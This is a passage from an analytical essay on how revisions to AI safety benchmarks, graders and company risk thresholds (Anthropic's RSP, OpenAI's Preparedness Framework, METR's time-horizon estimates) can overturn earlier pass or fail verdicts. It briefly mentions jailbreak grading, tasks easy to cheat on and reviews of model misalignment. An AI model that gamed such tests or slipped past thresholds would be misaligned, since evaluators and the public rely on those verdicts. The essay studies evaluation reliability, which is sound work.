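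*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests whether systems stay safe when users try to trick them, relies on a similar idea. Its graders, the best combination MLCommons tried, missed 16.4% of hazardous replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. MLCommons accepted the false alarms to miss fewer hazards. It warns against reading the unsafe rates as precise, and grades each system against a fixed reference system so that some of the shared error cancels.

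A rough calculation shows how much this can and can't do. If those error rates applied equally to every system, one that really gave hazardous replies 10% of the time would have a measured rate of

0.836 × 10% + 0.379 × 90% ≈ 42.5%,

and one at 20% would come out at 47.0%. The order is right, but a system with twice as many hazardous replies looks only about 11% worse.

The grader's errors may also differ between systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that a grader can be equally accurate on two equally safe systems and still give them different rates of unsafe replies. Suppose both systems give unsafe replies half the time, and the grader judges about 80% of each system's replies correctly. If it catches 95% of the first system's unsafe replies and wrongly flags 35% of its safe ones, the measured rate is 65%. If it catches 65% of the second system's unsafe replies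 and wrongly flags 5% of its safe ones, the measured rate is 35%. Comparing both systems with the same reference would not remove that difference.

Evidence is mixed on whether rankings stay stable when the grader changes. In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), four graders ranked 12 models on how well they followed written rules about safety and behaviour, and their rankings agreed at 0.995, where 1 is perfect agreement. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found much less stability in a study of general quality, not safety. Five graders compared answers from nine systems in 4,000 contests that people had already voted on. The graders' agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 on Kendall's scale. Han and Kim had publicly registered the hypothesis that rankings would stay stable before the study, and report that the data did not support it.

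### Corrections to tests of ability

The other re-scored tests mostly measure what models can do. None tests for a dangerous ability, but they show what tends to go wrong in tests that do. A model passes a dangerous-capability test by scoring low, so a correction that raises its score moves it closer to the limit.

Many corrections do raise scores, because a common fault is to reject correct work. In the office-work test that *WorkBench Revisited* corrected, a model could fail for drawing the right chart and saving it under a filename with the wrong end date. All ten tasks that asked for an email failed if the model copied the text faithfully, because the instructions and the answer key wrote line breaks differently. In another task, the answer key required moving a meeting to a time that the instructions forbade, so a model that refused was marked wrong. Had this been a test of dangerous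 ability with a limit of 50%, GPT-4, at 49% before the corrections and 57% after them, would have passed the faulty version and failed the corrected one. (The test also counts harmful side effects, such as emailing the wrong person, which is a matter of behaviour.)

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* describes a starker case. HAL, a public leaderboard, ran nine models on airline customer-service tasks with two kinds of agent software, one built for such tasks and one general-purpose. The grader started only when a conversation formally ended. The general-purpose software often finished in a way that did not count as an ending, so only 51% of its conversations reached the grader, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. Grading them afterwards raised its success rate from 30% to 43%, which turned a 13-point deficit against the other software into a tie. If a test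 of dangerous ability had the same fault, the ungraded conversations would count as evidence that the model was harmless.

The same study also re-graded τ²-bench. The benchmark's makers had announced the repair to its banking tasks, which reversed 4 of 136 orderings and overturned no pass. They had also changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks, but the release notes listed those changes without warning that scores were no longer comparable. When the study applied the new airline criteria to 800 older recordings, 77 verdicts, nearly a tenth, flipped, some in each direction. Many of the flips cancelled out, so no model's score moved by more than 7 points, though two models changed places. Changes to individual verdicts matter in safety testing, where one successful attempt at a dangerous task may count for more than the average.

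Because the telecom re-grade left out the simulated customer's tools, four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, one of them from 0.99 to 0.17. On a test of dangerous ability, where a low score is a pass, the same error would have produced a pass by a wide margin.

A revision can also change how systems rank without changing any individual mark. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined tests in which AI agents try to make software run faster. One test penalises slow results so heavily that a system's worst ten tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of its score weight. When the researchers capped the penalty, 8 of 28 head-to-head comparisons flipped. They also reran the tests' own reference solutions on four types of computer. In one test, only 11 of 140 solutions still met the test's standard on every machine, mostly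 because the original improvements were so small that slight shifts in the results were enough to overturn a pass.

Composite scores raise a simpler problem. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many capability tests into one index and rescales it when it revises the tests. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, detected five rescalings between September 2025 and October 2026. They linked the versions by estimating one fixed quality for each model and one adjustment for each date, much as economists link price indices. The linked scores rank models almost exactly as a separate scale they built from the individual test results does, with a correlation of 0.99.

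Rankings stay stable under a rescaling because it multiplies every model's score by about the same factor. But a stable ranking doesn't guarantee stable verdicts when the limit is fixed. If a rescaling cut all scores by a third, a model at 60 would drop to 40, below a danger limit of 50, even though the ranking hadn't changed. Rescaling the limit as well would fix this.

### Re-estimated and retired tests

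METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228. It repaired the test by removing or changing tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also added many new tasks, including long ones. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and accepts a "slight change in the quantity being estimated", so adding them redefined what the test measures.

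The revision lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. With a hypothetical danger limit of 180 minutes, GPT-5 would have passed the old version of the test and failed the new one. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days by the new estimates, compared with every 165 days by the old ones.

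METR had published wide error ranges with the old figures. GPT-5's range was 68 to 281 minutes, which includes the new estimate. Of the seven models for which METR lists both old and new figures, only that version of GPT-4 fell outside its old range, and it moved away from any danger limit. If an evaluator had passed models only when the top of the range was below the limit, the revision would have overturned no passes among these seven. This guard band was chosen for sampling error, but here it also covered the change of tasks. It may not always do so, because a new grader can move a score by more than any sampling error.

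In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistics. It fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length, and an unintended term had flattened the curves. Removing the term cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, without any new runs or changes to the marks. METR also tried other reasonable choices in its analysis. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, but only 7 hours and 11 minutes when METR left out the public tasks. Leaving them out changed most models' time horizons by 5% to 10%. The strongest models' results are the most sensitive to such choices because few of the tasks are hard enough for them. METR (2026) reported that even the larger set was nearly saturated.

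Sometimes evaluators abandon a test instead of revising it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a set of 500 real programming problems and described the ability to solve such problems as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomous models in the company's safety policy. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the test.

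OpenAI had examined 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults. Some tests required a particular function name that the instructions didn't specify, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Because OpenAI picked problems that a model had trouble with, the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems in the set. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so a model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 84%, compared with the best published score at the time of 80.9%.

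Those faults made models look less capable than they were. OpenAI also found a problem that inflated scores. All the leading models it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, so they must have seen them in training. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered nearly impossible. Nobody knows the net effect of these errors on a given model's score. A verdict that relied on this test can't be re-checked against a revised version, because there isn't one. OpenAI recommends a different test, SWE-bench Pro, but a result on other problems is new evidence and not a re-scoring of the old result.

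The set had already been repaired in 2024, when three experts checked each problem to remove these same faults. They evidently missed many, which supports the pessimist's suspicion that a repaired test still contains errors.

### What the cases mean for the five views

This evidence shows that large shifts happen and how they arise, but not how often revisions overturn passes. The audited tests are not a random sample. Researchers tend to investigate a test when something about it looks wrong, and a reversal makes a better paper than a confirmation. But they can only re-score tests whose makers publish recordings and code, and these may be more carefully run than the rest. They mostly can't re-score company tests for dangerous abilities, where the verdicts matter most. The re-scored tests also have no official safety limit, so the studies measure shifts in scores and ranks, and the flipped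 passes described here depend on invented limits.

The best single example supports the fallibilist. An untouched teapot has not fallen, regardless of an evaluator's rules. The old evaluator was wrong about this, and the new one is right. HAL's ungraded conversations are similar, since the agents had completed many of the tasks that the leaderboard listed as failures. But once the penalty for untouched objects is removed, π₀ and SmolVLA are about tied, and the large gap under the new evaluator depends partly on how it penalizes contact and failure. It is hard to name a fact about the two robots that would make one set of penalties correct.

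Someone who thinks criteria partly fix the meaning of "safe" would expect both that remainder and the graders' split over attack code with the harmful part left out. (Malcolm would say that VLA-Arena now has a new concept of falling, and Putnam would say that it has a better account of the old one.) Zhang's experiment fits this view less well. All 12 sets of instructions contained the same definition of harm, and nobody thinks that calling the grader "seasoned" changes what "harmful" means. Much of the variation between graders is an unintended difference in strictness.

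A defender of the record view can say that the old figures remain true as records of what the old evaluator computed. This holds for VLA-Arena's 6.36 if readers can tell which evaluator produced it, but for most of the leaderboard they had to work that out from an arithmetical accident. The record view also requires accurate records, and HAL had a worse problem there because its grader replayed the correct actions in the environment the agent had used, and the software stored them as the agent's own. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* found such actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had done nothing, yet the record showed a complete correct solution.

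The margin rule gives a practical test for the idea that a pass is as good as its ability to survive revision. GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 would pass under all 12 of Zhang's instructions, which is useful to know. But the graders in that experiment were all the same model, given different instructions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several safety graders with human judgements and found that, for some kinds of request, the graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, so a verdict could survive every one of them and still be mistaken.

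The validity approach explains why some conclusions survive a revision that invalidates others. A comparison of two versions of a request under one grader can hold up when the absolute rates do not, because it needs weaker premises. Writing down the premises would also have exposed some of the faults described here. Anyone who had to defend the claim that the leaderboard graded every conversation would have checked and found that it hadn't. People would have been less likely to write down the premise that the teapot's stored position is its actual position, because no one had considered that it could be false. Leaving the robot switched on and motionless and checking its score revealed that fault without anyone having to think of it first.

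## Whether it matters who revises the criteria, and when

Outsiders can check that a motionless robot has knocked nothing over, no matter who wrote the test or when. They can rarely check a verdict about a model's dangerous abilities this way. AI companies write the capability thresholds in their own safety policies, judge their own models against them, and revise them when they think it necessary. A company that finds its model has crossed a threshold may have to spend money or delay a release. If a company rewrites a threshold and its next model stays below it, readers have to decide whether it matters who changed the wording and how much those people already knew about the model.

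Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the easiest case to study because the company keeps a public changelog. The first version, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, reports in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

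### Anthropic's revisions, 2024 to 2026

When Anthropic first revised the policy, in October 2024, it also reported how well it had followed the original. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one field, it had not designed its tests to show the sixfold buffer that the policy required between current models and the danger level. The revised policy allowed six months between rounds and no longer fixed the size of the buffer. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, and said that the three-month deadline had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

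Both changes may have been improvements, but Anthropic was relaxing rules it had just broken, and it gave the missed deadline as one of its reasons. A revision made for that reason fails the condition suggested earlier for admissible revisions, that they should not be justified by how anyone scored.

Later revisions changed the thresholds and the safeguards themselves. (Version 3.2, left out of the table, changed only the oversight.)

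| Version | In force from | Main change | Kind | Could a verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the AI-research threshold into automating entry-level work and dramatically speeding up progress | Redefinition | Hardly, since a model below the old threshold was below both parts |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the attackers that security has to stop | Redefinition | Yes, from "not secure enough" to "secure enough" |
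| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrites the policy and drops the entry-level threshold | Redefinition and limit change | Yes, from "crossed" to "not crossed" |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Settles what a "doubling" of progress means | Choice between two readings | Yes, where the readings disagree |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Changes the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to replacing scarce experts | Redefinition | Yes, from "crossed" to "not crossed" |
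| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Requires overall progress to speed up, however much AI contributes to it | Redefinition | Yes, if progress would have slowed without AI |

None of these is a plain repair, like correcting an answer key. Anthropic might disagree about version 3.3, which it says makes the threshold "better track the threat model of concern". If the threshold is meant to measure the danger of new weapons, and its wording is only a proxy for that danger, then better wording is a repair. If it is meant to measure the ability that the wording describes, then Anthropic changed what it measures. Either way, a reader can still ask whether the same model would get a different verdict.

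The verdict in version 2.2 concerns the company's security rather than a model. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is the set of safeguards it uses for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons. Before May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated, state-controlled insiders from the threats those safeguards had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-controlled ones. A company that could not stop a skilled employee from stealing a model might therefore have failed under version 2.1 and passed under version 2.2. Anthropic argued that an attacker seeking weapons advice was more likely to get around a model's filters than to steal the model, and that few employees were capable of the theft. That argument may well be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards.

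Version 3.0 went much further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

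In April, Anthropic clarified a passage in Version 3.0 that readers had said was ambiguous. It described a danger level at which AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could have meant doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the amount researchers get done, and Anthropic chose the rate of improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the example of a field where computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, for an overall gain of ninefold. The rate of progress has doubled if the field makes two years' worth of gains in one year, which is an 81-fold improvement.

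The two readings can differ a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of progress grows with the square root of research output. If AI doubles researchers' output, progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.41, and output has to quadruple before progress doubles. A company whose research output has grown by a factor between two and four has then crossed the threshold on one reading but not on the other. The old wording left this case open, as the rule about vehicles in Hart's park leaves some cases open. Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to cross.

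Version 3.4 settled another doubtful case in the same direction. Suppose AI normally improves by 10 points a year, but has become harder to improve, so that the rate would now be 4 without AI tools and is still 10 with them. The tools have made progress 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but no faster than it used to be. This does not cross the threshold under version 3.4, which requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and also twice as fast as in the fastest extended period on record without that help. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend gives some reason to expect the trend to continue.

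### From help to replacement

The change to the weapons threshold is the one most likely to have affected an actual model. In version 2.1, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, instead concerns whether a team could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic specifies that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that the specialists number in the hundreds, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year is sensible because otherwise each new model would only have to look harmless compared with the one before.

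The older wording was about help, while the newer one is about replacement, and a model could help a team a great deal without replacing anyone. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Under a threshold for significant help, that last statement would nearly amount to a finding that the model had crossed it, but not quite, because a well-resourced threat actor need not be a state. The release decisions also did not depend only on the wording. Anthropic gave the version with the relevant safeguards lifted only to a small number of trusted partners, and put further safeguards on the version for general use. Still, someone who takes "below the threshold" to refer to the older wording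 will believe something that Anthropic's own experts did not.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to treat a model replacing a scarce expert as the main scenario, but he worries that Anthropic now considers only that one. A group might build a weapon by using a model to speed up the work of several ordinary scientists, even if the model could not replace any of them.

### Below the threshold in February, over it in November

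On 10 February 2026, while version 2.2 was still in force, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to set out the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain what it had done about them. Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5. The verdict mattered less because the company did much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

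Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold. Under the current policy, AI crosses the research threshold if it could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. A model able to do entry-level work would have crossed the old threshold but could still be far from the new one. The February verdict would therefore probably have held under the new threshold even if the staff who assessed Claude Opus 4.6 had been wrong about entry-level work.

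By summer the question was whether progress had doubled. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on Anthropic's filings, compares what the company and METR concluded about the models of 15 July. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. So the published phrase was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the figure was to 2.

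The uncertainty was far larger than the remaining gap of 0.03. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's wider estimate as roughly double the earlier rate, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. On this evidence, most of the METR researchers involved leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed in July, according to Zinner, while their colleague Ajeya Cotra thought in November that it had. With figures like these, small choices of wording can determine the verdict. If Anthropic had chosen in April to measure researchers' productivity, and if doubling productivity less than doubles progress, it would have been much harder to report in August that the threshold had not been reached.

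Anthropic then ruled against itself, and Zinner traces the steps through successive drafts of the company's share prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, had stated with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

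The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Anthropic also did not have to change its criteria, because version 3.4 already counts a doubling that the company can "observe or expect". If the wording had been only "observe", the November verdict might have been the opposite on the same evidence. Including expectations makes sense, because by the time test scores show that research has sped up, the research is already done. But outsiders cannot check a forecast about unreleased models, and the filing does not specify which models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects.

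A verdict against the issuer's own interest usually deserves more trust, and this was not Anthropic's only one. The Next Web reported that in August the company had also worsened one of its own February ratings. But a company selling shares may not mind telling investors that its research is accelerating. The consequences of the verdict are also unclear. Some of the policy's stricter duties apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold through models it expects but does not yet have, no existing model has to count as highly capable.

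### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026. One of its models had come near a "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it uses to rate dangerous abilities, and the company decided to rewrite the framework. According to Axios, on 18 August it also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success).

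In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A safety case can include evidence that a list of thresholds would ignore, and the earlier review catches risks that arise long before release. But it is harder to prove that a company's safety argument is inadequate than that its model has exceeded a numerical threshold.

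The timing looks bad for OpenAI, which changed its rules as a model approached them. Anthropic can point out that it restructured its policy before reaching the levels for which it doubted it could provide the safeguards alone. That defence covers the highest levels, but not the entry-level research threshold, which Anthropic could barely rule out two weeks before removing it. OpenAI's pause in training counts in its favour, because a company that wanted only to get a model past an inconvenient rule would have had less reason to stop training at the same time.

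### The case against changing and the case for it

thezvi expects an AI company whose model technically crosses a threshold, in a way that seems harmless, to modify the threshold or find another way round it. He also expects the reverse, that a company would treat an obviously dangerous model as over the threshold even if the wording let it through. He therefore takes the policies seriously but no longer literally. His objection is that the original idea was to agree in advance that if X happens, the company does Y. Companies in a hurry to release will always find reasons why X should not count this time, so he wants them to honour their thresholds even when doing so seems silly.

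He argues that companies should be able to relax their thresholds, because otherwise they would never dare to adopt strict ones. But he wants the bar for relaxing a threshold to be much higher, above all when a particular event is about to trigger that threshold.

In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) answers that the fixed thresholds did not work as intended and were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It calls this difficulty a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as the example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, because knowing the answers doesn't enable someone to make a weapon. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous too, and stronger models are available by the time such a study ends.

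In such cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Like a guard band, this protects the public from a wrong "below the threshold" result, but Anthropic found that it doesn't persuade anyone else. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence it could use to urge other companies and governments to act, and "we can't rule it out" was too weak for that.

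The companies are also right that keeping a bad criterion can be dangerous. If models can meet a threshold for novel weapons just by summarizing published papers well, staff will spend their time on those models and may miss one that could help create such weapons. The evidence that the research threshold is ambiguous is also fairly strong, since METR's outside researchers disagreed among themselves about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

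Ambiguity doesn't explain why every revision in the table that could alter a verdict makes a threshold harder to cross or a standard easier to meet. (The exception is version 2.1, which added the threshold for state weapons programmes, a danger that earlier verdicts had not covered.) Self-interest would produce this pattern, but so would honest revision. People notice that a threshold is too strict as soon as a harmless model nears it, because somebody has to pay for unnecessary safeguards, but a threshold that is too lax causes no trouble until something goes wrong. People who fix whatever problems they notice will therefore loosen thresholds more often than they tighten them, even if they originally set as many thresholds too lax as too strict. To counteract this, they would have to search for dangerous models that the thresholds let through.

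### What the date of a revision shows

Scientists have a related problem. A researcher who chooses the outcome measure, exclusions and statistical method after seeing the data can often find a combination that favours the hypothesis, and may do so in good faith. Pre-registration removes that freedom by having the researcher file the hypothesis and analysis plan in a dated public register before collecting the data. Han and Kim pre-registered their study of graders, so readers can be confident that they made their failed prediction before collecting the data.

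The same freedom affects a pass in the example of the five graders, whose counts for *m* ranged from 8 to 14. If the evaluators name grader B in advance, *m* passes with a count of 9, but it would have failed if B's count had exceeded the limit. If they decide that B is the best grader only after seeing all five counts, *m* would have failed only if every count had exceeded the limit.

A calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose 70% of models like *m* are safe, and that a fixed set of criteria passes 90% of the safe ones and 20% of the dangerous ones. (All these figures are invented.) After a pass, the probability that *m* is safe is

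(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.91.

After a fail, it is

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.23.

Now suppose that the developer revises the criteria whenever its model fails, and that half the time it finds a defensible new wording under which the model passes, whether or not the model is safe. In total, 95% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones then end up with a pass. Someone who hears only that *m* passed should put the probability that it is safe at

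(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.79.

Someone who knows that *m* failed first and passed only after the revision should put it at 0.23, the same as if there had been no revision. The new wording was equally easy to find whether a model was safe or dangerous, so finding it gave no information about *m*.

A revision that corrects a real fault is different, because it should succeed more often when the model is safe. In this example, dangerous models fail eight times as often as safe ones. A revision would therefore have to succeed eight times as often for safe models as for dangerous ones just to return the probability that the model is safe to 0.70, its value before the test.

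The date of a revision matters to readers who have to trust the reviser's judgement that the new wording is better, because they need to know whether the result could have influenced that judgement. Most people who read a verdict about novel weapons are in this position. The date doesn't matter to readers who can check the revision themselves. The new criteria and *m*'s replies are the same whether somebody wrote the criteria in March or in June, and if the criteria are good, *m* meets good criteria. For example, readers can see that an untouched teapot has not fallen without knowing when VLA-Arena rewrote its rule.

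Anthropic's first policy was closer to pre-registration than its later ones, since it relied on tests specified in advance. Version 2.0 replaced these tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. These disadvantages are more serious than they would be in research, because a bad safety test may let a dangerous model through, while a bad pre-registered analysis only wastes a study.

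Pre-registration still allows researchers to improve an analysis. They can carry out the plan they filed, report the result, and then add a better analysis, labeled as a later addition. *Beyond Omission* did something similar when it kept 95 of 99 as its result after raters had corrected the reference answers. A company could likewise judge its current model under both the old wording and the new, and base that model's safeguards on the result under the old wording unless the change corrects a demonstrable error.

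The comparison is imperfect because companies test models throughout training and use them internally for months, so the people revising a threshold usually have some idea of what the next verdict will be. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and the August Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so whoever revised the research threshold probably knew roughly how much those models were speeding up research. That knowledge may not have influenced the wording, but the 8 July date is not evidence that it didn't.

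### Outside reviewers and published redlines

Companies can reduce the need for trust by letting outsiders examine their verdicts. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must commission a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They receive a nearly complete report, have 30 days to comment, and may publish criticism that leaves out confidential details. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the reviewers and can request a review itself. thezvi notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report.

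METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, on two sets of terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but did neither.

For the review of automated research, METR had extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers speed up. According to Zinner, the redacted material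 included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its November determination five days later.

If Anthropic can veto METR's review but allows a favourable one to appear, the review means what it would have meant without the veto, provided METR did not soften it to get it published. The main harm comes when no review appears, because readers can't tell whether nobody wrote one or the company suppressed it. If several groups write reviews, the favourable ones may be the only ones published. A right to disclose redactions helps, but readers still don't see the missing evidence and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR did not write the threshold and has no model to release.

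None of these reviewers has to approve a change to the criteria. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The officer also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. About once a year a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover "substantive outcomes". So METR can object that Anthropic has misjudged whether progress doubled, but nobody outside the company has to agree that doubling is the right test. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

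Published redlines, copies of a document with the changes marked, are an easier safeguard. They prevent a company from changing a threshold unnoticed, and let anyone compare an old verdict with the new wording. Anthropic promises to publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect and to record what changed. But it provides redlines mainly for smaller revisions, such as versions 3.1 to 3.4. Its May list had none for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would mark almost all the text as changed, so a table matching each old threshold to its replacement would have been more useful for version 3.0. It would also have made it obvious that the entry-level threshold had no replacement.

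Redlines also don't show what the revisers knew. The changelog for version 3.4 comes closest to doing so. Anthropic admits there that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and describes the unclear case that prompted the change, in which AI keeps progress from slowing as it otherwise would have. It does not disclose whether its own figures showed this pattern in July.

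## What should happen to earlier passes when the criteria change

A redline shows readers that the criteria have changed, but not whether they can still rely on an earlier pass. In the 1,000-request example, *m* passed in spring with 8 unsafe replies against a limit of 10, but the version 2 grader marks 14 replies from that same test unsafe. The evaluators could handle the spring pass in any of five ways.

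Evaluators could let an earlier pass stand, with its date and version attached. Defenders of the record view would choose this, because a new grader cannot alter what the old one marked. Evaluators could also let the pass expire after a fixed period, even if no one has found a fault. Expiry makes most sense if criteria partly fix what "safe" means, since people will eventually use the word in a sense that the old pass never addressed. They could re-score the stored replies, the obvious check for anyone who values a pass by its ability to survive revision. They could re-run the test, as a fallibilist would want whenever the stored replies leave real doubt about how *m* behaves. Or they could withdraw the pass, as a fallibilist would on good evidence that *m* is unsafe. Someone who thinks in terms of validity arguments would withdraw only the conclusions that had lost their support.

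Evaluators can combine these options because a pass serves both as a record of what happened and as a reason for new decisions. They can keep an earlier pass on record but end its use in new decisions, as product certifiers have done for years.

### How product certifiers treat old passes

Cryptographic modules are hardware or software that encrypts data. US federal agencies must use modules that have passed tests against a government standard, whose current version, FIPS 140-3, replaces FIPS 140-2. NIST spread the change over six years. It began accepting modules for testing under FIPS 140-3 in September 2020 and stopped accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2 a year later. A module that had passed FIPS 140-2 could stay on the active list for up to five years, and agencies could choose one for a new system until 21 September 2026. NIST scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 validations to move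 to a historical list after that date. It supports buying and using historical modules for existing systems.

A vendor can therefore still say that its module passed FIPS 140-2 and keep supplying the module for systems that already rely on it, but cannot offer it for a new system as though the validation were current.

NIST can also end a validation when it withdraws an encryption method. It usually has to decide what happens to modules that rely on that method. For some methods it sets a date on which those modules become historical, and for others it sets no date and lets the existing validations stand.

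Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, gives cars up to five stars and prints the year of the test beside them to show which requirements the car had to meet. A rating expires once that year is more than six years past. According to Euro NCAP's *How To Read The Stars*, the old assessment is by then largely irrelevant for comparing the car with newer ones, even if the car hasn't changed. Until the rating expires, manufacturers have to confirm every year that the car still has the same safety equipment. Under Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Ratings* (2017), a manufacturer that sent no information about an updated model lost the rating, because Euro NCAP assumed that the new model fell short.

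People can easily mistake an expired rating for a failed one. The Range Rover earned five stars in 2012 and lost them in January 2019. The Car Expert's *How to understand Euro NCAP car safety ratings* says the car "no longer met the criteria for a five-star car". That may be true, but under the six-year rule the rating would have expired that month because of its age alone, without a new test.

Euro NCAP's Australasian counterpart, ANCAP, adopted the six-year limit for its older ratings at the end of 2022. It told carsales (2022) that cars built before the expiry date would keep their rating. Owners therefore don't lose the rating on a car they have already bought, though it looks odd that two identical cars built a week apart can differ in status.

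Article 44 of the EU AI Act also limits how long a certificate for a high-risk AI system lasts. The limit is five years for systems covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and four years for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification. The certifying body can extend the certificate after a new assessment. It must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate early if the system stops meeting the Act's requirements and the provider does not fix this in time. Article 44 does not list a revised technical standard as a reason to do so, so a holder could probably go on claiming conformity until the certificate expired.

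### How quickly AI systems outlast their tests

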